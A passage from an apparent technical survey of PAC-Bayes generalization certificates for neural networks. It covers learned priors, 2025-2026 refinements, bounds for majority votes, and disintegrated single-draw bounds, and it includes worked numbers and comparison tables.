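### A better training objective helps a little

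Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues looked for an objective closer to the kl form. For risks below 25%, the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge(p-q)^2/(2p)$, valid for $q<p$, is tighter than the one behind the square-root form. Solving it for the risk gives what they call the quadratic bound,

$$L(Q)\le\left(\sqrt{\hat L_S(Q)+c}+\sqrt{c}\right)^2,\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}.$$

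Suppose the training error is 1% and the numerator of $c$ is 600 nats, with 60,000 examples. The square-root form gives a bound of 8.1%, the quadratic form 3.7% and the kl form 3.1%. The quadratic form has a simple gradient, so one can train on it and still use the kl form for the final certificate.

They trained on a cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, but the theorem needs a loss between 0 and 1. So they raised any predicted probability below 0.00001 to that value, which capped the loss at about 11.5, and divided the loss by this maximum.

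The new objective made little difference on its own, and the prior mattered far more. For the fully connected MNIST network with a random prior (one centred on the random initial weights), the new objective lowered the certificate only from 33.04% to 31.55%.

### Priors learned from part of the data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained a network on the first half in the ordinary way, with dropout to limit overfitting, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. Starting from that prior, they trained the posterior on all 60,000 images but computed the certificate on the second half only.

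The prior can be learned from data, provided that data is not also used to compute the bound. Given the first half of the data, the prior is a fixed distribution and the second half is still an i.i.d. sample, so the proof holds with $n=30{,}000$. The posterior may use both halves, because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once. The empirical risk, however, must be computed on the second half alone. Because the bound divides the KL divergence by $n$, halving $n$ doubles the contribution of each nat.

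This works well when a network does most of its learning on the first half of the data. The KL divergence then measures only the distance between the network trained on that half and the final posterior. For the fully connected network, the certificate fell from 31.55% to 2.79%, compared with a test error of 2.02% for the Gibbs predictor. For a small convolutional network, the certificate fell from 21.65% to 1.55%, compared with a test error of 1.04%.

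In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy tried using the whole training set both to train the prior and to compute the bound. They trained the prior with a noisy optimizer and used an argument from differential privacy to account for the reuse. With the same fully connected architecture, their tightest bound was 21%, for a Gibbs predictor with a 12% error.

With the learned prior, the differences between predictors nearly disappeared. The fully connected network had a test error of 2.02% as a Gibbs predictor, 1.86% as a mean network and 1.89% as a majority vote of 100 samples. For the convolutional network, the errors were 1.04%, 1.05% and 1.04%. Under the random prior, the convolutional Gibbs predictor made about twice as many errors as the mean network, 5.13% against 2.57%. Presumably a prior centred on a good network can be narrow, so the networks drawn from the posterior hardly differ. But the certificate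 still covers only the Gibbs predictor.

But much of the improvement comes from training the prior on data, which leaves less learning for the bound to cover. The convolutional prior's mean network already had a test error of 1.04% before any posterior training, and the Gibbs predictor had the same error afterwards, with a KL divergence under 10 nats. In the limit where the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the certificate is just a test on held-out data. If the prior's mean network also had an error of 1.04% on the 30,000 held-back images, an ordinary held-out bound would limit the risk of that one fixed network to about 1.2% at the same confidence level. So the 1.55% certificate is strong evidence that the Gibbs predictor has a low risk, but it explains very little about why training on the first 30,000 images produced a network that generalizes. Dziugaite and Roy's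 16.1% bound is a much weaker guarantee, but it covers everything the network learned after its random initialization.

The posterior can learn more than the prior did, but the certificate then gets worse. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also ran the convolutional experiments with the KL term weighted down by a factor of 1,000 during training. With the random prior, the Gibbs predictor's test error fell from 5.13% to 3.05%, while the certificate rose from 21.65% to 28.24%. With the learned prior, the test error fell only from 1.04% to 1.01%, while the certificate rose from 1.55% to 2.96%.

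CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was harder. For a network with 15 layers and about 13 million weights, the best certificate was 19.54% when half of the 50,000 training images were used to learn the prior. It fell to 16.67% with 70% of the images, although this left only 15,000 for the bound. In the second case, the Gibbs predictor's test error was 14.75%, compared with 14.13% for ordinary training on all the data.

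The published certificates for learned priors look slightly too low, for two reasons. The first is that the calculation seems to have divided by too many images. With 30,000 images and a 2.5% failure probability, the confidence term alone adds 0.00032 to the right-hand side of the kl bound. But the kl divergence between the convolutional network's training error of 1.27% and its certificate of 1.55%, which should equal the whole right-hand side, is only 0.00027. The figures do fit if the calculation divided by all 60,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 figures fit a division by 50,000. If that is what happened, the correct certificates would be about 1.7% for the convolutional network, 3.2% for the fully connected one and 17.6% for the best CIFAR-10 network.

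The other reason is that they chose settings such as the prior's width by looking at the certificates. Each setting that changes the prior counts as another prior, and the theorem covers only one. A union bound over the settings would correct for this, but they treated the correction as negligible. For 600 combinations it is 6.4 nats, which adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the 1.55%. Neither correction changes the overall conclusion.

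### Refinements in 2025 and 2026

Reordering hidden units is one of two ways that different weights can give the same function. The other is specific to ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can greatly change the KL divergence from a fixed Gaussian prior. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a network with a single hidden unit, the divergence grows with the square of the scaling factor.

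They use this by choosing the rescalings of the prior and posterior that give the lowest KL divergence. The rescaled distributions produce the same functions with the same probabilities, so the training error and the risk do not change and the bound stays valid. A change of variables makes the search for the best rescaling convex, so their algorithm converges to the global optimum. In their experiments with fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the KL divergence typically fell by a factor of about four and the bound by a factor of about two. Some vacuous bounds became nonvacuous, but they still apply to a distribution over weights rather than to a single network.

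An even lower KL divergence exists in principle, because merging equivalent weights can only reduce it. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to samples from two distributions never makes the distributions easier to tell apart. Rouchouse and colleagues could not compute this lower value for general Gaussians. Reordering hidden units poses a similar problem. Dziugaite and Roy showed that averaging over a finite set of symmetries, with a prior that treats them all alike, lowers the KL divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For 600 hidden units this limit is $\ln(600!)$, or about 3,240 nats, but nobody knows how to compute the actual reduction.

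Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, applies the same inequality with a Dirichlet process, a distribution over data distributions, as the prior. To draw a network, one draws a data distribution and trains on it, so the prior and posterior over data distributions induce a prior and posterior over weights. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the posterior and prior over weights is at most the KL divergence between the posterior and prior over data distributions, however many weights the network has. The claimed certificates on MNIST are 8.8% to 9.4% for networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights. They too would apply to a distribution over networks.

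The next step of the argument appears to be wrong. To get a number, the theorem divides the data space into cells and uses the KL divergence between the cell probabilities. But merging data points into cells can lower the divergence far below the value the bound needs. The theorem allows any division, including a single cell that holds everything, which makes the divergence zero. The bound would then imply that the training error nearly equals the risk for every network trained this way, which is false for networks that fit random labels. Until someone repairs this step, the 8.8% to 9.4% figures are not certificates.

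*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) returns to Langford and Caruana's idea of matching the noise to each weight's sensitivity, but derives the best noise for each layer with a formula instead of a search. The Gaussian posterior appears only in the proof, and the resulting bound applies to one fixed network. The bound depends on the size of the network's weights and on its margins, the gaps between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes.

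Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, drop the KL term, so their bound isn't a PAC-Bayes bound. They train the deployed network on all the data, and five more networks that each leave out a different fifth. For each of the five, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels every left-out image by a vote among the training images closest to it in that network's last hidden layer. The rate at which this classifier is wrong plus the rate at which it disagrees with the network bounds the network's error. They then use unlabelled images to measure how often each of the five networks disagrees with the deployed one. Adding this third rate, with allowances for sampling error, bounds the deployed network's error.

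The certificates are 2.6% on MNIST, 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. Measuring the error of each of the five networks directly on the images it had not seen would give a bound at least as good, because this error is never more than the sum of the first two rates. So the certificates' tightness does not come from the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is instead useful for separating errors in the learned representation from errors in the final layer.

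They also certify the nearest-neighbour classifier by itself, applied to features from a network that someone else trained on other data. With features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, the certificate was 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. These certificates do not cover the pretrained network's own classifier.

The table gives KL values for learned priors as ranges because the published figures are rounded and the number of examples used to compute them is uncertain.

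| Work | Data and network | KL (nats) | Certificate | Test error | Predictor certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langford and Caruana | Synthetic data (100 examples) and ADULT (200), 2 hidden units | under 100 on the synthetic data | nonvacuous | Gibbs about 0.5 points above the trained network on ADULT | Gibbs predictor |
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST in two classes, 471,000 weights | 5,144 | 16.1% | Gibbs 3.4%, trained network 1.8% | Gibbs predictor |
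| Dziugaite and Roy | Same data, 2.4 million weights | 8,558 | 22.3% | Gibbs 3.5%, trained network 1.5% | Gibbs predictor |
| Dziugaite and Roy | Random labels, 472,000 weights | 201,131 | vacuous | Gibbs 50.3%, trained network 50.8% | Gibbs predictor |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected, random prior | about 8,300 | 31.55% | Gibbs 9.21%, mean 5.58%, vote 5.72% | Gibbs predictor |
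| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected, learned prior | 30 to 60 | 2.79% | Gibbs 2.02%, mean 1.86%, vote 1.89% | Gibbs predictor |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional, random prior | about 6,200 | 21.65% | Gibbs 5.13%, mean 2.57%, vote 2.61% | Gibbs predictor |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional, learned prior | under 10 | 1.55% | Gibbs 1.04%, mean 1.05%, vote 1.04% | Gibbs predictor |
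| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 70% of the data | under 20 | 16.67% | Gibbs 14.75%, mean 14.80%, vote 14.76% | Gibbs predictor |
| Rouchouse and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected; CIFAR-10, convolutional | about a quarter of the value before rescaling | about half the value before rescaling | 2.5% on average for MNIST, 14% for CIFAR-10 | Gibbs predictor |
| Vashishtha | MNIST, 7,850 to 4.2 million weights | computed on data cells | 8.8% to 9.4% claimed, proof doubtful | – | Gibbs predictor |
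| Göring and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | none | 2.6%, 12.4%, 44.6% | – | Trained network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, DINOv2 features | none | 1.4%, 23.1% | 0.9%, 20.9% | Nearest-neighbour classifier on fixed features |

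## Averaging or voting over the distribution

The most direct way to replace the Gibbs predictor with a fixed one is to average or vote over the outputs of all the networks in the distribution. This needs no further training, and the Gibbs bound carries over, loosened by an amount that depends on the loss function.

### Averaging under a convex loss

A loss is convex in the network's output if the loss at the average of two outputs is never more than the average of their two losses. Write $f_w(x)$ for the output of the network with weights $w$. Jensen's inequality extends the property from two outputs to the whole cloud:

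$$\ell\big(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[f_w(x)],\,y\big)\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big].$$

For a convex loss, the risk of the averaged predictor is at most the Gibbs risk. A Gibbs certificate therefore also holds for the averaged predictor, with no added term.

Cross-entropy is convex in the probability of the correct label, so the averaged predictor's loss is never greater than the networks' average loss. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303 nats, which average 1.204. The averaged predictor gives the label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. The same inequality holds for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' capped cross-entropy if the cap is applied to each network before averaging.

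A bound on the averaged predictor's cross-entropy risk also limits its error rate. When the predictor picks a wrong label, it gives the correct one a probability of at most half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The error rate is therefore at most the cross-entropy risk divided by $\ln 2$. A certificate of 0.1 nats limits the error rate to 14.4%, but one above 0.693 nats gives no information about it.

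### Why a vote can be almost twice as bad

The 0-1 loss isn't convex, and a vote can do worse than the Gibbs predictor. To see by how much, let $s(x,y)$ be the share of the cloud's probability mass that misclassifies the example $(x,y)$. The Gibbs risk $L(Q)$ is the average of $s$ over fresh examples. If the majority vote errs, at least half the mass must have voted for wrong labels, so $s\ge\frac12$. Markov's inequality then gives

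$$L(\mathrm{MV}_Q)\le\Pr\left[s\ge\tfrac12\right]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}[s]=2L(Q),$$

where $\mathrm{MV}_Q$ is the majority vote. This is the factor-2 or first-order bound, and Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, trace it to John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor's work in 2002.

Two networks are enough to bring the vote's error close to its limit of twice the Gibbs error. If network A has weight 0.51 and is wrong on 10% of inputs, and network B has weight 0.49 and is never wrong, the vote always follows A, so its error is 10%. The Gibbs predictor uses A only 51% of the time, so its error is 5.1%.

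The vote can even have a higher error than every network in it. Suppose 101 networks have equal weights and, on a tenth of the inputs, 51 of them err, while none err on the rest. If these errors are spread evenly across the networks, each network has an error of about 5%, while the vote's error is 10%.

In practice votes usually do better than the Gibbs predictor, because errors made by different networks tend to cancel. But the factor-2 bound must also hold in the worst case. It turns Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% certificate into 32.2% for the vote. For Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' fully connected network with a random prior, it turns 31.55% into 63.1%, although the vote's test error was only 5.72%. Having ten classes adds some slack, because the correct label can win with 40% of the votes if no other label gets as many.

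### Bounds that use correlated errors

The first-order bound depends only on the average of $s$, so it is the same whether the networks in the distribution all fail on the same 10% of inputs or each fail on a different 10%. The vote errs on 10% of inputs in the first case but may never err in the second.

Masegosa and colleagues apply Markov's inequality to $s^2$ instead of $s$, which gives

$$L(\mathrm{MV}_Q)\le 4\,\mathbb{E}[s^2].$$

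The quantity $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, called the expected **tandem loss**, is the probability that two networks drawn independently from the distribution both err on the same fresh example. If a large number of networks each have an error of 5% and err independently, the expected tandem loss is 0.25%, so the second-order bound is 1%, compared with 10% for the first-order bound. If all the networks agree everywhere, the expected tandem loss equals the Gibbs risk and the second-order bound is twice the first-order one.

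With two classes, the tandem loss is the Gibbs risk minus half the probability that two sampled networks disagree. The second-order bound is therefore the better one exactly when that probability exceeds the Gibbs risk. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so unlabelled data can help, but Masegosa and colleagues estimate that it takes more than $n^2$ unlabelled examples to beat a direct estimate of the tandem loss from $n$ labelled ones.

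The tandem loss on fresh data is unknown, so it needs a PAC-Bayes bound of its own. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors and all $\lambda$ between 0 and 2,

$$L(\mathrm{MV}_Q)\le4\left(\frac{\hat T_S(Q)}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)\,n}\right),$$

where $\hat T_S(Q)$ is the average tandem loss on the training examples. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the theorem in the same form. The KL divergence counts twice because the bound concerns pairs of networks. One can choose $\lambda$ after seeing the data, and the kl form with the same ingredients is tighter still.

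For a deep network, doubling the KL loosens the bound considerably. In the earlier worked example, with a KL of 5,000 nats and a Gibbs certificate of 11.2%, the first-order bound on the vote is 22.4%. The second-order bound in the kl form is at least 61%, even with a training tandem loss of zero. The correlation between errors has little effect on the bound when the KL term accounts for most of the certificate.

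Masegosa and colleagues tested the bounds on random forests, which take a vote among decision trees that are each trained on a random sample of the data. The examples a tree didn't train on give an unbiased estimate of its error. The tests used forests of 100 trees on 16 datasets of 3,000 to 70,000 points. With equal weights on the trees, the second-order bound was tightest on 5 datasets, and the first-order bound was tightest on most of the others.

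The second-order bound was more useful for choosing the weights. Minimizing the first-order bound put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees and made the vote considerably worse on test data for every dataset. The weight concentrates because the Gibbs risk is the weighted average of the voters' risks, so moving weight from a worse voter to a better one always lowers it. Minimizing the second-order bound spread the weight over many trees and typically left the test error unchanged or lowered it.

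Shawe-Taylor and David Hardoon (2009) and Alexandre Lacasse and colleagues (2010) developed the **binomial bound**, which uses groups of $N$ networks instead of pairs. It averages over examples the probability that at least half of $N$ sampled networks err, then doubles the result. The doubling is necessary because when $s$ is exactly one half, a sample of $N$ networks might contain a wrong majority only half the time. With $N=1$ this is the first-order bound.

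All these bounds replace the vote's actual loss on an example, which is 0 or 1, with a smoother penalty that is never smaller:

| Share of the cloud that errs, $s$ | Vote's loss (two classes, ties count as errors) | First-order penalty, $2s$ | Second-order penalty, $4s^2$ | Binomial penalty, $N=11$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
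| 100% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A larger $N$ brings the penalty for examples with $s$ below one half closer to zero. But the KL divergence is $N$ times as large for groups of $N$ networks, so for a deep network the same problem gets worse.

The **C-bound**, which Lacasse and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses the average and the variance of $s$ together. If $V$ is the variance of $s$ across examples and the Gibbs risk is below one half, the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality gives

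$$L(\mathrm{MV}_Q)\le\frac{V}{V+\left(\frac12-L(Q)\right)^2}.$$

Suppose ten equally weighted networks each err on a separate tenth of the inputs. Exactly one network errs on each input, so $s$ is always 0.1 and its variance is zero. The C-bound is 0, which is the vote's true error, while the second-order bound is 4% and the first-order bound is 20%.

If the true risk and variance were known, the C-bound would always be at least as tight as the second-order bound. When they are estimated from data, the uncertainty about both enters the C-bound's denominator as well as its numerator, which loosens the bound and makes it hard to minimize. In Masegosa and colleagues' experiments, the second-order bound was tighter than the C-bounds on four of the seven two-class datasets.

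### The partition bound

Leblanc and Germain start from an identity that holds for any fixed predictor $h$, not only for a vote. Divide the inputs into those that $h$ gets wrong and those it gets right. Let $a_1$ be the average error rate of the cloud on the first group, and $a_0$ its average error rate on the second. The Gibbs risk is the weighted average of the two,

$$L(Q)=a_1L(h)+a_0\big(1-L(h)\big),$$

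and solving for the risk of $h$ gives

$$L(h)=\frac{L(Q)-a_0}{a_1-a_0}$$

whenever $a_1$ and $a_0$ differ. If the Gibbs risk is 10% and the cloud errs on 80% of draws where $h$ is wrong and 5% where $h$ is right, then the risk of $h$ is 6.7%.

An upper bound on $L(h)$ requires an upper bound on the Gibbs risk, which PAC-Bayes supplies, and lower bounds on $a_1$ and $a_0$. For a majority vote, $a_1$ is at least one half, because the vote errs only where at least half the distribution's mass errs, and $a_0$ is at least zero. Substituting these values gives the factor of 2 again, so improving on it requires a higher lower bound on $a_1$.

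When a vote among a finite list of voters is wrong, the share of the weight that errs often has a floor above one half. With three voters of equal weight, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it is at least 2/3 when the vote is wrong, and the factor in the bound falls from 2 to 1.5. In general, the floor is the smallest total weight of at least one half that some subset of the voters can have. Finding it means splitting the weights into two groups that are as equal as possible and taking the heavier one, which is the partition problem. This is hard in the worst case, but in these experiments a solver needed only about 10 to 125 milliseconds.

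The floor holds with certainty for any set of weights, so one can adjust the weights after seeing the data without needing another probabilistic bound. Leblanc and Germain first minimize the Gibbs certificate, then look for weights with a higher floor, for example by setting the smallest ones to zero or by shifting weight from the smallest to the largest.

The posterior can also be a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of positive weights. Each draw is then a complete weighted vote. When the vote at the centre is wrong, most votes drawn near it are wrong too, and the guaranteed minimum for that share can be well above one half. For example, if the Dirichlet parameters sum to 100 and the most even split between the two sides of the vote is 55 to 45, at least about 84% of the drawn votes are wrong whenever the central vote is. The central vote's error rate is then at most about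 1.2 times the average error rate of the drawn votes.

Their experiments cover seven two-class datasets and five with more classes. The voters on the two-class datasets were decision stumps, rules that compare one feature with a threshold. On the others, they were 200 trees, 100 trained on each half of the data and evaluated on the other half. Each method minimized its own bound, so the rows below differ in both the vote and the bound. Each cell gives the certificate and then the test error, averaged over five runs.

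| Dataset | First-order | Second-order | Binomial | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 46.9%, 22.2% | 52.9%, 15.8% | 51.4%, 24.1% | 23.2%, 21.7% |
| CODRNA | 40.2%, 12.0% | 47.4%, 11.7% | 42.8%, 15.2% | 24.7%, 23.6% |
| SVMG | 17.4%, 7.0% | 28.2%, 7.0% | 22.0%, 7.0% | 8.7%, 7.0% |
| FASHION | 40.7%, 17.1% | 58.6%, 13.0% | 49.9%, 13.0% | 26.6%, 25.4% |
| MNIST | 26.9%, 8.0% | 44.7%, 4.4% | 35.8%, 4.3% | 23.6%, 22.6% |
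| SENSOR | 16.8%, 4.1% | 21.2%, 3.9% | 15.3%, 3.0% | 1.4%, 0.4% |

The partition bound gave the lowest certificate on all twelve datasets. On ADULT, its certificate was half the first-order one, with no loss of accuracy relative to the first-order vote, but the second-order vote had a much lower test error (15.8%). On SENSOR, its certificate and test error were both far lower than those of the other methods.

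On CODRNA, FASHION and MNIST, the vote with the lower certificate was much less accurate. On MNIST, the vote with the lowest certificate made about five times as many errors as the one that minimized the second-order bound. A Dirichlet posterior on the same trees had a test error of 4.3% and a partition bound of 31.3%, but Leblanc and Germain reported the posterior with the lowest certificate, which was categorical, meaning that it picks a single voter at random for each query.

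A categorical posterior can easily bring the factor close to 1 by giving nearly all the weight to one voter, but the vote is then essentially that voter's prediction. This may have happened on several datasets. On SVMG, the partition bound is exactly half the first-order bound and the test error is identical, as one would expect of a single stump. An error of 22.6% on MNIST is also more plausible for a single tree than for a forest.

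For a Gaussian distribution over neural networks, the partition bound does not obviously improve on the factor 2. The share of the distribution that errs can take any value, including values just above one half, so the lower bound on $a_1$ stays at one half. Leblanc and Germain leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

The identity also applies to the trained network, but then $a_1$ may be small. If networks drawn from the cloud err only a tenth of the time on images that the trained network gets wrong, a Gibbs risk of 3.4% means the trained network's risk could be as high as 34%. One could try to estimate $a_1$ from the training images that the network gets wrong. But Leblanc and Germain's bound for this estimate requires a network chosen before seeing the data, and it divides the KL by the number of those images. Dziugaite and Roy's trained network got about 55 wrong, so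 the KL would be more than 90 nats per image.

### When the average is itself one network

For some architectures, the average over the cloud has a formula, and running it takes little more than running one network. Langford and Shawe-Taylor used the simplest case in 2002. A linear classifier with weights $v$ answers $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $v\cdot x$. If $v$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $w$ and a variance of 1 in every direction, then $v\cdot x$ is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot x$ and standard deviation $\|x\|$. Averaging the answers gives

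$$\mathbb{E}_v[\mathrm{sign}(v\cdot x)]=\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt2\,\|x\|}\right),$$

where erf, the Gaussian error function, is an S-shaped curve from $-1$ to $1$. It has the same sign as $w\cdot x$, so the majority vote over infinitely many classifiers always gives the same answer as the mean classifier. The factor-2 bound therefore certifies one ordinary linear classifier, and the same holds for any distribution that is symmetric around $w$.

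Scaling up $w$ makes the noise smaller relative to $w$. If $w\cdot x$ is twice $\|x\|$, about 2.3% of the classifiers drawn from the distribution classify $x$ differently from the mean classifier. Doubling $w$ reduces this to about 0.003%, but it also quadruples the KL from a prior centred at zero, $\frac12\|w\|^2$. Margin arguments use this trade-off to certify the mean network in other settings.

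Letarte, Germain and colleagues (2019), in *Dichotomize and Generalize*, extended the formula to networks whose units all output $+1$ or $-1$. With one hidden layer of $d$ units, the hidden layer can only produce $2^d$ patterns $b$. The average output is

$$F(x)=\sum_{b\in\{-1,1\}^d}\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{w_2\cdot b}{\sqrt{2d}}\right)\Pr(b\mid x),$$

where $w_2$ contains the mean weights of the output unit and $\Pr(b\mid x)$ is the probability that a network drawn from the cloud produces the pattern $b$. This probability is a product of simple erf terms, one for each hidden unit. So $F$ is a fixed function of the mean weights, but it is not the mean network, which would apply hard signs to them.

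The sum has 1,024 terms for 10 hidden units and about $10^{30}$ for 100, so Letarte and colleagues approximate it by sampling patterns, which makes the computed answer slightly random again. For deeper networks, the exact average requires summing over combinations of patterns in all the layers. They avoid this by giving each path through the network its own copy of the weights, with independent noise, which lets them compute one layer at a time but makes the KL larger. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the KL includes the squared distance that the first layer's weights have moved from the prior 100 times.

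For these networks, the Gibbs certificate bounds the linear loss $\frac12(1-yF(x))$ of the averaged predictor $F$ with no extra factor. But to bound the error rate of the sign of $F$, Letarte and colleagues again have to multiply the certificate by 2.

The exponential sum disappears if the output layer only adds up the hidden units with fixed weights $u_k$, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

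$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k u_k\,\mathrm{sign}(v_k\cdot x)\right]=\sum_k u_k\,\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt2\,\|x\|}\right).$$

The right side is an ordinary network with one hidden layer of erf units, for inputs scaled to a fixed length. This network is the exact average of a distribution over networks with sign units, which is needed only for the proof. Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj used this idea in 2022 to prove bounds for shallow erf networks with fixed weights. It doesn't extend directly to deeper networks, because the next layer would apply a nonlinear function to the sum, and averaging a nonlinear function's outputs generally doesn't give the same result as applying the function to the average input.

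### Running the average, or replacing it

Most large networks have no such formula, so one has to sample. A vote of 100 networks takes 100 times the computation of a single network per query. For a network with a billion weights at 16 bits each, storing all 100 takes 200 gigabytes instead of 2. Storing only the means, standard deviations and random seeds, and regenerating the noise when needed, would save memory but not computation.

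A stored set of 100 networks only approximates the average over the whole cloud. The factor-2 bound applies to a vote among them, with their average risk in place of the Gibbs risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99% probability over the draw, this average exceeds the Gibbs risk by at most 15 percentage points for 100 networks and 1.5 points for 10,000. The actual difference is probably much smaller when the networks in the cloud have similar risks, but this bound does not depend on that similarity.

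Distillation is the usual way to avoid running many networks for each prediction. It trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the averaged outputs, and only the student is deployed. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't carry over to the student, because it limits the risk of the average and the student is trained separately. The student could match the average on every input used for distillation and still differ from it elsewhere.

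The student's error rate is at most the average's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree on fresh inputs. If the average has a certified error of at most 10% and the student disagrees with it on at most 3% of fresh inputs, the student's error is at most 13%. Establishing the 3% requires a separate measurement on inputs not used for distillation.

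## One network drawn at random

Drawing one network from the posterior and keeping it takes less computation than running or distilling the whole distribution. The standard certificate gives only a weak limit on that network's risk, through Markov's inequality. A disintegrated bound gives a much tighter limit with almost no extra computation, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the joint draw of the training set and the network.

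### The derivation

Write $Q_S$ for the posterior that some training procedure produces from the training set $S$. The proof of the kl form started from an inequality about networks drawn from the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w))}\right]\le 2\sqrt n.$$

An average over the prior can be rewritten as an average over the posterior by giving each network the weight $P(w)/Q_S(w)$. Moving that weight into the exponent gives

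$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_S}\left[\exp\left(n\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w)\big)-\ln\frac{Q_S(w)}{P(w)}\right)\right]\le 2\sqrt n.$$

Now apply Markov's inequality to the pair $(S,w)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and one draw $w$ from $Q_S$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(w)\,\|\,L(w)\big)\le\frac{\ln\frac{Q_S(w)}{P(w)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

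This is the kl form with the KL divergence replaced by the log density ratio at the drawn weights. Both sides now refer to one network, so the proof doesn't need Jensen's inequality.

The standard theorem holds for all posteriors at once because its proof introduces the posterior after applying Markov's inequality. Here the proof introduces it before, so the bound covers only one posterior per training set, the output of a procedure chosen in advance. This restricts very little in practice, because the procedure may search through a million posteriors for the one with the lowest KL.

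The average of the log density ratio over draws from $Q_S$ is exactly the KL divergence, so a typical draw pays about what the Gibbs predictor pays. For Gaussians one can see how much the price varies. Suppose the prior has mean $m$, the posterior has mean $\mu$, and every weight has standard deviation $\sigma$ under both. A drawn network has weights $\mu+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise, and

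$$\ln\frac{Q_S(\mu+\epsilon)}{P(\mu+\epsilon)}=\frac{\|\mu-m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\epsilon\cdot(\mu-m)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the KL divergence. The second has mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With a KL of 5,000 nats, the standard deviation is 100 nats, or 2% of the KL. In the earlier worked example, with 60,000 training examples and a training error of 1%, a draw whose second term is two standard deviations above the mean gets a certificate of 11.5% instead of 11.2%.

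The 5% failure probability now covers both the random training set and the random draw of the network, and the theorem doesn't determine how it divides between them. The bound might fail for 5% of draws on every training set, or for all draws on 5% of training sets. A smaller $\delta$ limits both kinds of failure. With $\delta=0.0001$, the bound holds for at least 99% of draws on at least 99% of training sets, and this adds only 6.2 nats compared with $\delta=0.05$.

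### Who found it

Olivier Catoni published a bound of this kind in 2007, as did Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret. Catoni's bound replaces the KL in his earlier formula with the log density ratio. Blanchard and Fleuret generalized the Occam bound, which gives every predictor on a list a share of the failure probability. Their method, "Occam's hammer", limits the probability of drawing a predictor whose own bound fails.

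In 2020 Omar Rivasplata and colleagues replaced $n\,\mathrm{kl}$ in the derivation with an arbitrary function $\phi(w,S)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\phi(w,S)\le\ln\frac{Q_S(w)}{P(w)}+\ln\left(\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\,\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim P}\left[e^{\phi(w',S')}\right]\right).$$

As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out, this turns almost every PAC-Bayes bound into a version for a single draw. The proof is so close to the usual one that Alquier stops halfway through and describes the rest as "essentially Chernoff bound + rearrangement of the terms".

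For more than a decade, though, nobody seems to have trained a network on such a bound. The penalty depends on the particular noise drawn, which makes it awkward to minimize.

### The Rényi version

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) replaced the log density ratio with a quantity that is the same for every draw. The journal version of their work is *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard et al., 2024). They use the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

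$$D_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right)^\alpha\right],$$

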